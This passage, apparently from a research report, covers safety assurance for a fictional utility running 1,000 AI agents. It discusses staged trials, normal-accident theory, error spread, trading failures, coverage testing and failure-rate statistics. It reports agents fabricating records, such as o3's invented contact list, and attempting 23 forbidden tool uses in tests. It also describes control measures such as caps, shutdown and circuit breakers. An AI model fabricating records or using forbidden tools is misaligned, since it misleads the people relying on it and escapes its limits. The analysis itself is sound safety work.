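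The company can then return the agents to service in stages. At first the agents only make proposals, which engineers compare with what the existing system does. These proposals can't hurt anyone because they aren't carried out, but engineers also can't see how other agents would respond to them. In the next stage, a small share of the agents do real work, and if the results are good, the company extends the change to all of them.

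Suppose 50 agents take part in the second stage for 30 days. At 200 actions each, they take 10,000 actions a day. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, as before, the company can expect

10,000 × 30 × 1/100,000 = 3

harmful actions. If the new agents are twice as dangerous, it can expect six. These are averages, and the actual count varies by chance. If the failures are independent and the company rejects the agents after six or more harmful actions, it will wrongly reject normal agents about 8% of the time and accept the doubly dangerous ones about 45% of the time. If it rejects them after five, these errors become about 18% and 29%.

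To bring both below 5%, the company would need a trial of about 180 days, rejecting the agents if it saw 26 or more harmful actions. The expected number would be 18 at the normal rate and 36 at double the rate. Running all 1,000 agents would produce the same evidence in nine days, with the same expected number of harmful actions. A small trial spreads the harm over a longer period and gives the company time to stop, but the company still learns the rate by letting harmful actions happen.

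The trial provides almost no evidence about the worst hazard. If 1% of the harmful actions are unsafe switching requests, the expected number in 30 days is 0.03. Even if the new agents made ten times as many such requests, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in that time.

It helps to count events that are more common than accidents and might lead to them. If the 50 agents make one false record in every 1,000 actions, they will make about 300 in 30 days. At double the rate they would make about 600, and the difference is easy to detect. But the company can use this count to judge safety only if false records and accidents increase together.

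A small trial also leaves out most of the interactions. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, about 0.25% of the pairs among 1,000 agents. Some problems may therefore appear only when most of the agents are using the new version. The company can reduce this risk by expanding in several steps, perhaps from 50 agents to 200 and then 500, and keeping the old version ready at each step.

### Rules for change in other fields

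Medicine and nuclear power already have rules for systems that need checking after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *predetermined change control plans*, which authorise a limited range of changes to a device in advance. Under a similar plan, the network company might replace the records agent's model whenever the new one passes an agreed set of tests, but it would need fresh approval before giving the agent access to breakers. According to Mirto and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices is final, while its broader guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a draft. A change plan covers only intended changes, so it wouldn't cover an unplanned, gradual shift in the meaning of "complete".

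The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor devices after they reach the market and to document the results. Monitoring of this kind can reveal unplanned changes, but it depends on somebody recognising a problem. If an agent's false record leads to an accident weeks later, the people involved may report the accident as a controller's mistake and never mention the agent.

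Nuclear regulators use periodic safety reviews, on which the International Atomic Energy Agency issued guidance in 2013. These reviews take place at set intervals, even if nobody has declared a change. This makes them the best match for drift, although agents can change much faster than reactors and would need far more frequent reviews.

None of these regimes offers a ready-made method for agents. Mirto and colleagues find that medical regulators now expect evidence throughout a product's life, while the engineering research on how to produce it is still fragmented. The network company can still borrow all three triggers: a planned change, a reported problem and a date.

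### Expiry dates and owners

Richard and colleagues propose that where evidence is missing, the remaining uncertainty should have defined expiry conditions and an owner. The network company could apply this to each piece of evidence in its safety case:

| Evidence | Expires | Owner | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the key boxes | After 12 months or any repair | Head of substation engineering | The switching agent loses access to the breakers concerned |
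| Visits showing that crews take the key | After six months, or when the scheduling agent's texts change | Field safety manager | People take over the release of lines |
| The records agent's baseline | After 90 days, or when its model, instructions or tools change | Head of maintenance records | A clerk confirms every "complete" |
| A sample of "complete" entries checked with crews | After 30 days | Head of maintenance records | The scheduling agent stops using these entries to release lines |

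The expiry dates cover changes that the company doesn't know about, which the listed events would miss. The last column matters most, because a busy manager can postpone renewing the evidence if its expiry has no consequence. The owner therefore needs the authority to restrict the agents and enough staff to renew the evidence, whether or not the owner is also legally responsible for an accident. Somebody outside the department should have to approve any extension, because the evidence may well expire during a storm, when everyone wants the agents to keep working.

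The intervals in the table are guesses. Richard and colleagues say a primary unresolved question is how large a change should lead a company to retest, roll back or retire a system. The company could start with short intervals and lengthen them if it finds no change in several renewals in a row.

### The public as test subjects

The obvious objection is that this approach uses the public as test subjects. Repair crews and hospital patients haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and a company could use the promise of later evidence to excuse weak evidence at the start. The trial's calculations support this objection, since the company learns the rate of harmful actions by waiting for them to happen.

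Supporters reply that the company can keep the exposure limited and reversible. It can first run the agents without letting their actions take effect, then give real work to only 50 of them, and return to the old version within minutes if needed. They can also point out that agents will change in service whether or not anybody measures it, so a company that collects no evidence exposes the public to the same drift without learning from it.

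This is a good reply for errors that somebody can undo, such as a crew's wasted journey, but much weaker for errors that can kill. Reversibility may also depend on circumstances. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, although a refund, for example, can become irreversible once it settles. Cutting power to a hospital is easy to reverse while its generators are running, but if they have failed, a patient may die before anyone restores the supply.

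Before any agent does real work, the company therefore needs protection against fatal errors that doesn't depend on the results of the trial, such as the key circuit and a second supply to the hospital. It should also decide by then how many harmful actions will end the trial, because managers who choose the number after the first few accidents will find it easy to explain each one away.

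## The case for limiting the number, authority and interdependence of agents

The network company plans to run 1,000 agents if its 50-agent trial goes well. Supporters of the fourth view question that plan. If nobody can show that 1,000 connected agents are safe, they want the company to build a simpler system that somebody can assure. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, stress that large-scale deployment is a choice. They want potential adopters to ask whether to use agents at all, and warn that interaction failures could be especially serious in sectors such as infrastructure.

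### Perrow's normal accidents

The theory behind this view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see, which Perrow called complex interaction. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to pause or improvise. Small failures can combine unexpectedly in a complex system, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

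Perrow doubted that better management could make systems safe if they were both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems need people on the spot who can work out what is happening and respond, but tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict or improve some less dangerous technologies.

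Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable in how their parts interact. Agents could make those interactions less predictable. In the line 14 case, a crew leader's text message set off a chain of two records and three agents that ended with a live line. The company can loosen the coupling in its own paperwork, even though it can't slow down electricity. For example, it could wait ten minutes after a job is marked "complete" before releasing the line, and text the crew leader in the meantime.

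### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley gave a more hopeful account. They studied organisations that did dangerous, complex work with few accidents, including US air traffic control, Navy aircraft carriers and the Californian electricity company PG&E. They attributed these records to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and authority that shifts to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop operations. This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma because the same organisation follows strict central rules in normal times and relies on local judgement in an emergency.

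The network company can't assume that its agents will behave like those sailors. It can instruct every agent to stop when something looks wrong, but Weng and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers when other agents disagreed.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history looked like a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had strict discipline and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan found many near misses, including some that safety measures had helped to cause. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed aircraft.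 An officer stopped them before take-off.

Sagan also found that organisations often explained away near misses to protect their reputations, and so learned little from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. Supporters of the Berkeley research can still point out that the worst accident never happened.

Neither theory offers a good way to measure complexity or coupling, so people who already know a system's accident record can easily classify the system to fit it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make a more useful criticism in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), where they argue that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, for example by dividing the airspace into sectors with controlled handoffs. If so, its good record supports reducing interdependence as well as having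 a good safety culture.

### How far an error spreads

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why the number of connections matters. Suppose that a false entry reaches 12 agents, and that each accepts it with probability 0.1 and passes it on to 12 more. Each faulty agent then produces, on average,

12 × 0.1 = 1.2

further faulty agents. The error still dies out by chance about two times in three. Otherwise it keeps spreading until it runs short of new agents to reach. If the links are random, it will end up in about a third of the company's 1,000 agents.

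If each agent's output reaches only eight others, the figure is 0.8. The average size of an outbreak, including the first faulty agent, is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

Better checks can have the same effect as fewer readers. With 12 readers and an acceptance probability of 0.06, each faulty agent makes an average of 0.72 others faulty, and the average outbreak is about 3.6 agents. But the company can count readers, whereas it has to estimate how often they will accept an error. It also needs a safety margin, because if the acceptance probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12 with eight readers, the average outbreak grows from five agents to 25.

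The model's weakest assumption is that every error is equally easy to reject. Suppose instead that all the agents run on the same AI model and so accept the same one in ten false entries and reject the rest. The average acceptance rate is still 0.1, but each accepted entry spreads to all eight readers, then to all of their readers, and eventually to nearly every connected agent. Cutting the number of readers to four would only slow the spread. Dividing the agents into 20 groups of 50 that share no records would confine it to 50 agents.

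Reid and colleagues describe such an error in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error.

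### Whether adding agents helps

If bigger groups of agents did much better work, limiting their size would mean much worse work. The broadest test so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared one agent with four kinds of group on web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a group couldn't do better just by using more computing.

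| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Error amplification in the traces | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 | None possible |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their results are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
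| Hybrid | An orchestrator assigns the work, and agents also message one another | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Over all tasks and groups, the average change was a loss of 0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, the centralised group raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On Minecraft planning, every group did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was needed.

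The amplification value of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, based on their recorded text, of how much extra work their errors caused. It doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Amplification also had no significant effect on success once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups. The last column of the table supports Perrow better. The hybrid groups, which had the most complicated pattern of communication, had by far the most coordination failures.

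The researchers also report that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked on software repair and command-line work. However, the statistical effect behind it became uncertain when they allowed for having only six kinds of task.

The experiments used up to nine agents with two of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while debating groups using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer. Larger groups also used more of their fixed computing allowance on communication. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and the fitted trend predicts 157 turns for ten agents. A company that paid for more computing might lose less performance by adding agents, and newer models might coordinate better.

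*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later experiment on building web applications, found that computing use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both total use and use per agent rose. This result concerns computing use, so it doesn't show that eight agents are safest or support the figure of eight readers in the model of spread.

None of these experiments came close to 1,000 agents or measured physical harm, but they suggest that the company should use groups of agents for work that divides naturally, such as comparing hundreds of inspection reports. Returning a line to service is a strict sequence of steps, more like the Minecraft task, so adding agents may only add handoffs.

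### Limits the company can set

The simplest limit is to replace an agent with a fixed workflow, in which an ordinary program determines the steps and a language model handles only some of them. For crew messages, the model could fill in a structured handoff form, and the program would return incomplete forms to the crew leader and send complete ones to a clerk. The model could still misread a message, but it couldn't close the job in a way the program doesn't allow. Reid and colleagues recommend considering a workflow before an agent. They found that some companies already place similar restrictions on agents that deal with customers, often with only one agent active at a time.

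Where the company needs agents, it can cap how many run at once. This matters most if agents can start others. If one agent starts three, each of those starts three more, and this continues for five rounds in total, 364 agents will be running. The platform that runs the agents has to enforce the cap, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction about numbers. The platform can also cap how often agents use tools and how much computing they consume.

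Authority should shrink at each delegation. Suppose a scheduling agent is allowed to move any repair this week, and it asks a sub-agent to find a new time for the work on line 14. The sub-agent should get only the permissions it needs, which are to read the rosters and propose one change. Limiting permissions this way doesn't solve what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission gets another agent to act for it. A scheduling agent that can't operate breakers could still ask the switching agent to close one. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend a new check at every privileged action to confirm that the person behind the request has authorised it.

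Permissions and agents should both expire. If an agent's permission to change the schedule ends at three o'clock, a delayed message can't make it act at five. Shutdown must reach every sub-agent, or the agents an orchestrator started may keep working after the company stops it. A time limit is a backup in case the shutdown signal gets lost. The company also needs to define safe stopping points, because an agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence could leave the network in a worse state than if it had finished.

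In software engineering, a *circuit breaker* is an automatic halt that takes effect when activity crosses a threshold. The network company's circuit breaker might slow the agents after they release 10 lines in an hour, require a person's approval after 15, and stop all releases after 20. Like a cap on the number of lines out of service, it can stop some of the unforeseen combinations that worried Perrow.

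### Two failures in automated trading

Financial markets have relied on interacting programs for decades. These two cases show how halts and limits work at machine speed, although the programs weren't language models and the losses were financial.

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the futures regulator, traced the fall partly to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. These traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to figures quoted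 in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra volume led the program to sell faster, although there were few real buyers.

The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. The pause came exactly at the day's lowest price, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM). CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with stopping the fall and points out that share prices, which had no such protection, kept dropping. CME has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its account.

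Other halts made matters worse. Many trading firms had their own safety thresholds, which led their programs to stop offering to buy or sell shares. This protected each firm but left the market short of buyers and sellers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the shortage led to some trades at less than a penny and others at $100,000. The network company could have the same problem in a storm if hundreds of agents each decided that conditions were too unusual and stopped. It needs to coordinate these halts and have people ready to take over. American exchanges later introduced coordinated pauses for individual shares.

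Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began in its own software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program, and a setting intended for the new code reactivated it. The old program kept sending orders because it no longer tracked whether earlier ones had been filled. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the old program run there too. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million.

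Advisor.ca reports that an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but according to a case summary by the legal education company Quimbee, it couldn't stop orders when the firm exceeded its limits.

A rule requiring pre-trade limits was already in force. According to Mondaq, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and effective from 2011, requires firms to have controls on erroneous orders, duplicates and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight's controls were inadequate, so the rule didn't prevent the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule. If the loss had grown at a constant rate, a limit that stopped trading after five minutes would have reduced it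 from $460 million to about $51 million.

The network company should therefore place its limits where they can block actions, as it does with the guard on a breaker. A program that blocks any release after the 20th in an hour is much more useful than a dashboard showing that agents have released 40 lines. Halting is easier for an exchange than for the network company, because most trades can wait but a hospital without power may not be able to. So a limit on releases must let a controller restore an urgent supply after separate checks on the crew.

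### What the limits cost

Limits can remove much of the benefit of agents. A company that allowed only single agents would have lost the large gain on financial analysis. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations often get agents approved by restricting them to narrow procedures, which rules out more flexible uses. At the network company, a cap sensible on a calm day could delay repairs in a storm and leave people without power for longer.

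Reducing the links between agents can also make the company rely heavily on one orchestrator. If all messages among 1,000 agents go through it, there are 1,000 links to check instead of 499,500. But if the orchestrator sends a false instruction to all 1,000 agents and each accepts it with probability 0.1, about 100 will accept it at once. If the orchestrator fails, all the work stops. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised groups did better on web research with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round, which may tempt companies to economise on the orchestrator. The network company would do better to use several orchestrators, each responsible for a small group, and to make them ordinary programs where the work allows.

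Work that agents no longer do may return to people, who also make mistakes. Suppose the company cuts its 1,000 agents to 200, and people take over the other 160,000 actions a day. If agents still cause harm once in 100,000 actions and people do so once in 50,000, the company can expect

40,000/100,000 + 160,000/50,000 = 3.6

harmful actions a day, up from two. If half of the transferred work turns out to be unnecessary, the total falls back to two. The rates are invented, and the total doesn't show how serious the errors are or how many happen together. People who do some of the work every day will also be better prepared to take over when the agents have to stop.

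The company should therefore start with the limits that return little work to people. It can remove permissions that agents rarely use, separate records that don't need to be shared, and replace agents that work in a strict sequence with workflows. Before it cuts the number of agents further, it should compare how often agents and people make harmful mistakes when doing the same work.

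## How much testing can cover

To compare how often agents and people make harmful mistakes, the network company has to measure both rates, and it would like to do so before any agent can hurt anyone. Supporters of a whole-system safety case think that tests before use can support a claim about the whole group if the company declares an operating envelope and tests within it. Supporters of operational evidence reply that these tests show only how the group behaved in the conditions that testers happened to sample. The two sides disagree about how far the company can reason from the situations it tested to the ones it didn't, though both accept that no one can test everything.

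### Combinations of agents and settings

The 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and

(1,000 × 999 × 998)/6 = 166,167,000

groups of three. At one test a second, the pairs would take about six days and the groups of three more than five years. Three agents can also act in six different orders, and testing every order would take over 31 years. These figures leave out what the agents remember, which tools they use and how they word their messages. Sorting the agents into 12 roles would leave only 364 combinations of three but, as with pairs, this helps only if agents in the same role behave alike.

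Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale, and engineers often deal with it through *combinatorial testing*. They list the settings that might affect a program and choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair. The network company could test its records agent in the same way:

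| Test | Weather | Crew's report | Shift change under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Free text | Yes |
| 2 | Calm | Form | No |
| 3 | Storm | Free text | No |
| 4 | Storm | Form | Yes |

Testing every pair of values instead of every combination eliminates more tests as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from any two settings.

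These tests will trigger any fault that appears whenever two particular values occur together, but they may miss one that needs three. For example, none of the four tests has a free-text report during both a storm and a shift change, so if the records agent makes its mistake only then, it will pass all four.

Engineers can cover combinations of three or more settings by running more tests. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, about 40% of failures depended on a single setting, another 30% on two settings together, and almost 90% in total on three or fewer. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, reports that neither it nor other researchers had found a failure involving more than six settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue that if engineers knew the largest number of settings that any fault depends on, testing every combination of that many settings would be effectively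 as good as testing everything, at least for settings with few possible values. They add that nobody can know this number in advance.

Agents weaken the guarantee because an agent that fails once may not fail again under the same conditions. Suppose the records agent misreads a free-text report during a storm in only one run out of 50. Testers then need 149 runs of that test for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, and 596 runs if they repeat all four tests as often. A crew leader's wording and an agent's memory can also vary in many more ways than a setting with two or three values. The evidence for a limit of six comes from ordinary software and may not apply to agents.

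### Coverage of a workflow's structure

A company can also check whether its tests have used every agent, permission and handoff at least once. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) represent a workflow as a graph of agents and tools and set four criteria. The tests should reach every agent, make each agent use every tool it is allowed to use, try to get each agent to use every tool its rules forbid, and produce every handoff the workflow allows. A forbidden tool counts as covered only if the record shows a refusal, a block or an attempt to use it. If the agent simply never used the tool, the test may never have tested the rule.

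One example is an airline's customer service system, in which one agent directs enquiries, one answers questions and one changes seats. Two of the agents have one tool each. The four criteria produce 13 items to cover: three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four handoffs.

For each item, a language model writes a customer's message that should produce the behaviour without naming the agent or tool. A program then checks the record of what the agents did, and the model can revise the message up to four times. In another workflow, the intended behaviour was for an assistant to hand a customer over to a Spanish-speaking one. The model's first message was a request for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered in Spanish. The fourth was a request to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed the customer over.

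Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten small workflows, and their tests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handoffs. Their abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the results for the individual workflows add up to the lower figures. Most misses involved agents several handoffs from the start or agents whose roles overlapped. The tests also got agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses, in six of the ten workflows. Each evaluation was run only once, with one fairly small model and simulated tools, so these rates are weak evidence about other systems. Whatever the true rate, each of the 23 attempts still gives an engineer a specific weakness to fix.

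This kind of testing is quick. The largest workflow had 12 agents, and testing its tools and handoffs took a little over five hours, or about two minutes per item. If the network company has 12 roles and 50 tools, testing all 600 combinations of role and tool would take less than a day at that pace.

Tests could achieve full coverage and still miss the mistake on line 14. The tests would have included the records agent updating a job, the scheduling agent releasing a line and the switching agent closing a breaker, and each action would count as covered even if the job's status was false. Each coverage criterion concerns one agent or one link, so none requires a test that follows an error through all three agents. The agents also affect one another through the maintenance record, and a graph of declared handoffs doesn't show that path. Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that full coverage doesn't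 guarantee safety. Measuring coverage does show whether testers have overlooked a recently added permission.

### What a clean test shows about the failure rate

Coverage tells the company which conditions it has tried. To estimate how often the agents cause harm, it needs statistics. Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that *N* actions in a row are harmless is

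(1 − p)^N.

If *p* is large, a long run without harm is unlikely. Testers can therefore look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/N.

After *N* actions without harm, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3/*N*. To show that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, they need about 300,000 actions without harm. The network company's agents take that many actions in a day and a half.

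The agents also have to get through all 300,000 test actions without a harmful one. If their true rate is one in 100,000, testers should expect three harmful actions, and there is only a 5% chance of seeing none. Even agents ten times safer than that would fail about a quarter of the time. Even if they pass, the claim is weak, because a rate of one in 100,000 still allows two harmful actions a day.

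The worst hazard requires much more testing. If 1% of harmful actions are unsafe switching requests, one action in ten million is such a request. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes 30 million actions without one, or 150 days of work by all 1,000 agents. Showing that failures occur less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, makes this argument using the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

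They also examined whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from the trend as they fixed each fault. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing whether two checkers fail independently is just as hard. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. The network company would face the same problem if it wanted to claim that two AI checkers almost never miss the same dangerous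 record.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Aircraft makers can build up evidence in stages because they start with justified confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for its whole service life on the first day. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so the makers might need confidence for 100,000 hours, and 10,000 hours of successful tests could be enough. Each year of safe flight then supports confidence in the next. The company could reason this way about its key circuit, but not about the agents, because it lacks that initial confidence in them.

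### Actions that fail together

The rule of 3/N assumes that actions are independent, but an agent with a false belief may act on it many times. Suppose the 300,000 test actions fall into 300 groups of 1,000, each of which is five days' work by one agent with a continuous memory. Suppose also that the correlation between actions in a group is 0.01. For events this rare, when one action in a group is harmful, each of the others has about a 1% chance of being harmful too. Each harmful action would therefore come with about ten others in its group on average, so testers would have fewer separate chances to notice a problem.

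Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they treat patients in groups, for example by clinic. They use a correction called the design effect, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials under varying small sample structures* works out for groups of this size:

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.01 = 10.99.

The 300,000 actions therefore count as about

300,000/10.99 ≈ 27,300

independent ones. The testers can now claim only that the rate is below about one in 9,100, and they need 3.3 million harmless actions to get back to one in 100,000. The correction comes from studies that estimate averages, so it gives only a rough guide for rare events.

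*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that in the extreme case where everyone in a group is identical, measuring more than one member adds nothing. The company would then have 300 useful observations and could claim a rate below one in 100.

Testers can reduce the correlation by resetting each agent's memory after every few actions. But the company's working agents will keep their memories for months, so these tests would leave out one of the most likely causes of repeated mistakes. A better plan is to estimate the correlation from a more common error, such as false records, and collect enough long runs to allow for it.

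### Variation between runs

Chance also affects comparisons between two designs. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) originally set out to test whether agents do better when they can learn from earlier failures. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks under three arrangements, two with a shared store of failures and one without.

On the first attempt at each task the store was empty, so neither use of it could make any difference. Even so, two arrangements that sent equivalent requests to the model differed by 10 percentage points in their success rates. Another pair differed by 18 points, which remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the 10-point difference disappeared and the 18-point difference became three points in the other direction. They had set the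 model to vary its answers as little as possible, but small differences in a simulated customer's words could still change the rest of a conversation.

Richard and colleagues cite this study for the finding about seven of ten coordination designs. Over both runs, the difference between the two equivalent arrangements averaged five points, with a 95% range from −2 to 12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published results from eight papers with that range, and seven of the reported gains were below 12 points. They call the comparison "not a verdict", because the published results came from different models, tasks and measures. The variation was also much smaller on a set of 30 airline tasks. Some of the seven gains may well be real, but a single comparison of this size can't establish that.

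The network company would have this problem if it tried to show that a structured form works better than free text. If its results varied as much as those in the customer-service experiment, it would need to run 249 tasks under both designs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, and 1,003 tasks for a five-point improvement. If the company tries several designs on 100 tasks and keeps the one with the best score, that design may have scored best by chance.

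### Deciding whether an action was correct

All these calculations depend on testers recognising harmful actions. A *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether behaviour was correct. A calculator can be checked against another calculator, but the records agent is harder to check because "complete" is a valid entry and is usually right. A tester who sees only the maintenance record would count the mistake on line 14 as a success.

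The same problem arises in drug studies. When a study finds no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Suppose the network company's oracle detects only one harmful action in five. If it detects no harm in 300,000 actions, the company can claim only that the rate of harmful actions is below one in 20,000, rather than one in 100,000.

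The best oracles use information that the agent lacks or can't change. In a simulation, the testers know that the crew is at tower 7 because they put it there. A program can then check after every step whether any line with a crew on it is live. This check doesn't require a correct schedule for comparison, so it works even for plans nobody anticipated. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used a benchmark with a similar advantage, which checks the final state of a database instead of judging whether the agent's answer sounds right.

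Other requirements are much harder to check this way. Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends on context and unfolds over time. A controller might reasonably want an agent to report a doubtful message on a calm morning but wait for a second message during a storm. Experts could disagree about individual cases, and judging 300,000 actions would take them far too long.

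Companies are therefore likely to use a language model as the judge. The judge may share the agent's mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found when models marked one another's answers. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used a judge from the same class of model as the agent to find the causes of 30 failures. It placed 77% of the causes earlier in the conversation than the part their system had been checking. They treat this result only as a hypothesis, because they had no second judge and didn't measure how well the judge agreed with people.

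When harmful actions are rare, even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If three of 300,000 actions are harmful, it will flag about 3,000 harmless actions and, on average, 2.7 harmful ones. People then have to find the few real problems among the false alarms. If the company adjusts the judge to flag fewer actions, it may miss all three harmful ones.

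The company should test the judge separately. By the same 3/N rule, the judge must catch all of 300 harmful examples before the company can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. Few companies will have 300 real examples, so most will have to create some. Results on created examples show only how well the judge handles mistakes that people thought of.

### What researchers have tested

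Published research gives the company only limited help. For their mapping study, Mirto and colleagues selected 262 papers on validating agents and related systems from 4,767 records. About 80% of these papers appeared in 2025 or 2026. They counted 105 papers on behaviour and 14 on validity over time, which suggests that researchers have concentrated on what agents do during a test. The work on groups of agents consists mainly of benchmarks.

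Benchmarks usually avoid the oracle problem because somebody has written down the correct result for each task. The network company can't do this for most of its messages. A high benchmark score may help the company choose a model, but it needs a further argument to show that its own group of agents is safe.

One person selected the papers for the mapping study, and of the records that came from only one source, half were from one engineering database. The study doesn't assess the quality of the papers, so the few on validity over time could contain better evidence than the many on behaviour. Still, the field is young, and researchers have had little chance to find out whether test results predict what happens after months of service.

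### Getting more from each test

Supporters of testing before use have good answers to some of these objections. Testers don't need to try every combination if they can sample scenarios from the declared envelope in the proportions that will occur in service. A sample of 300,000 messages can support a claim about many millions of others, just as a well-designed poll can represent a country.

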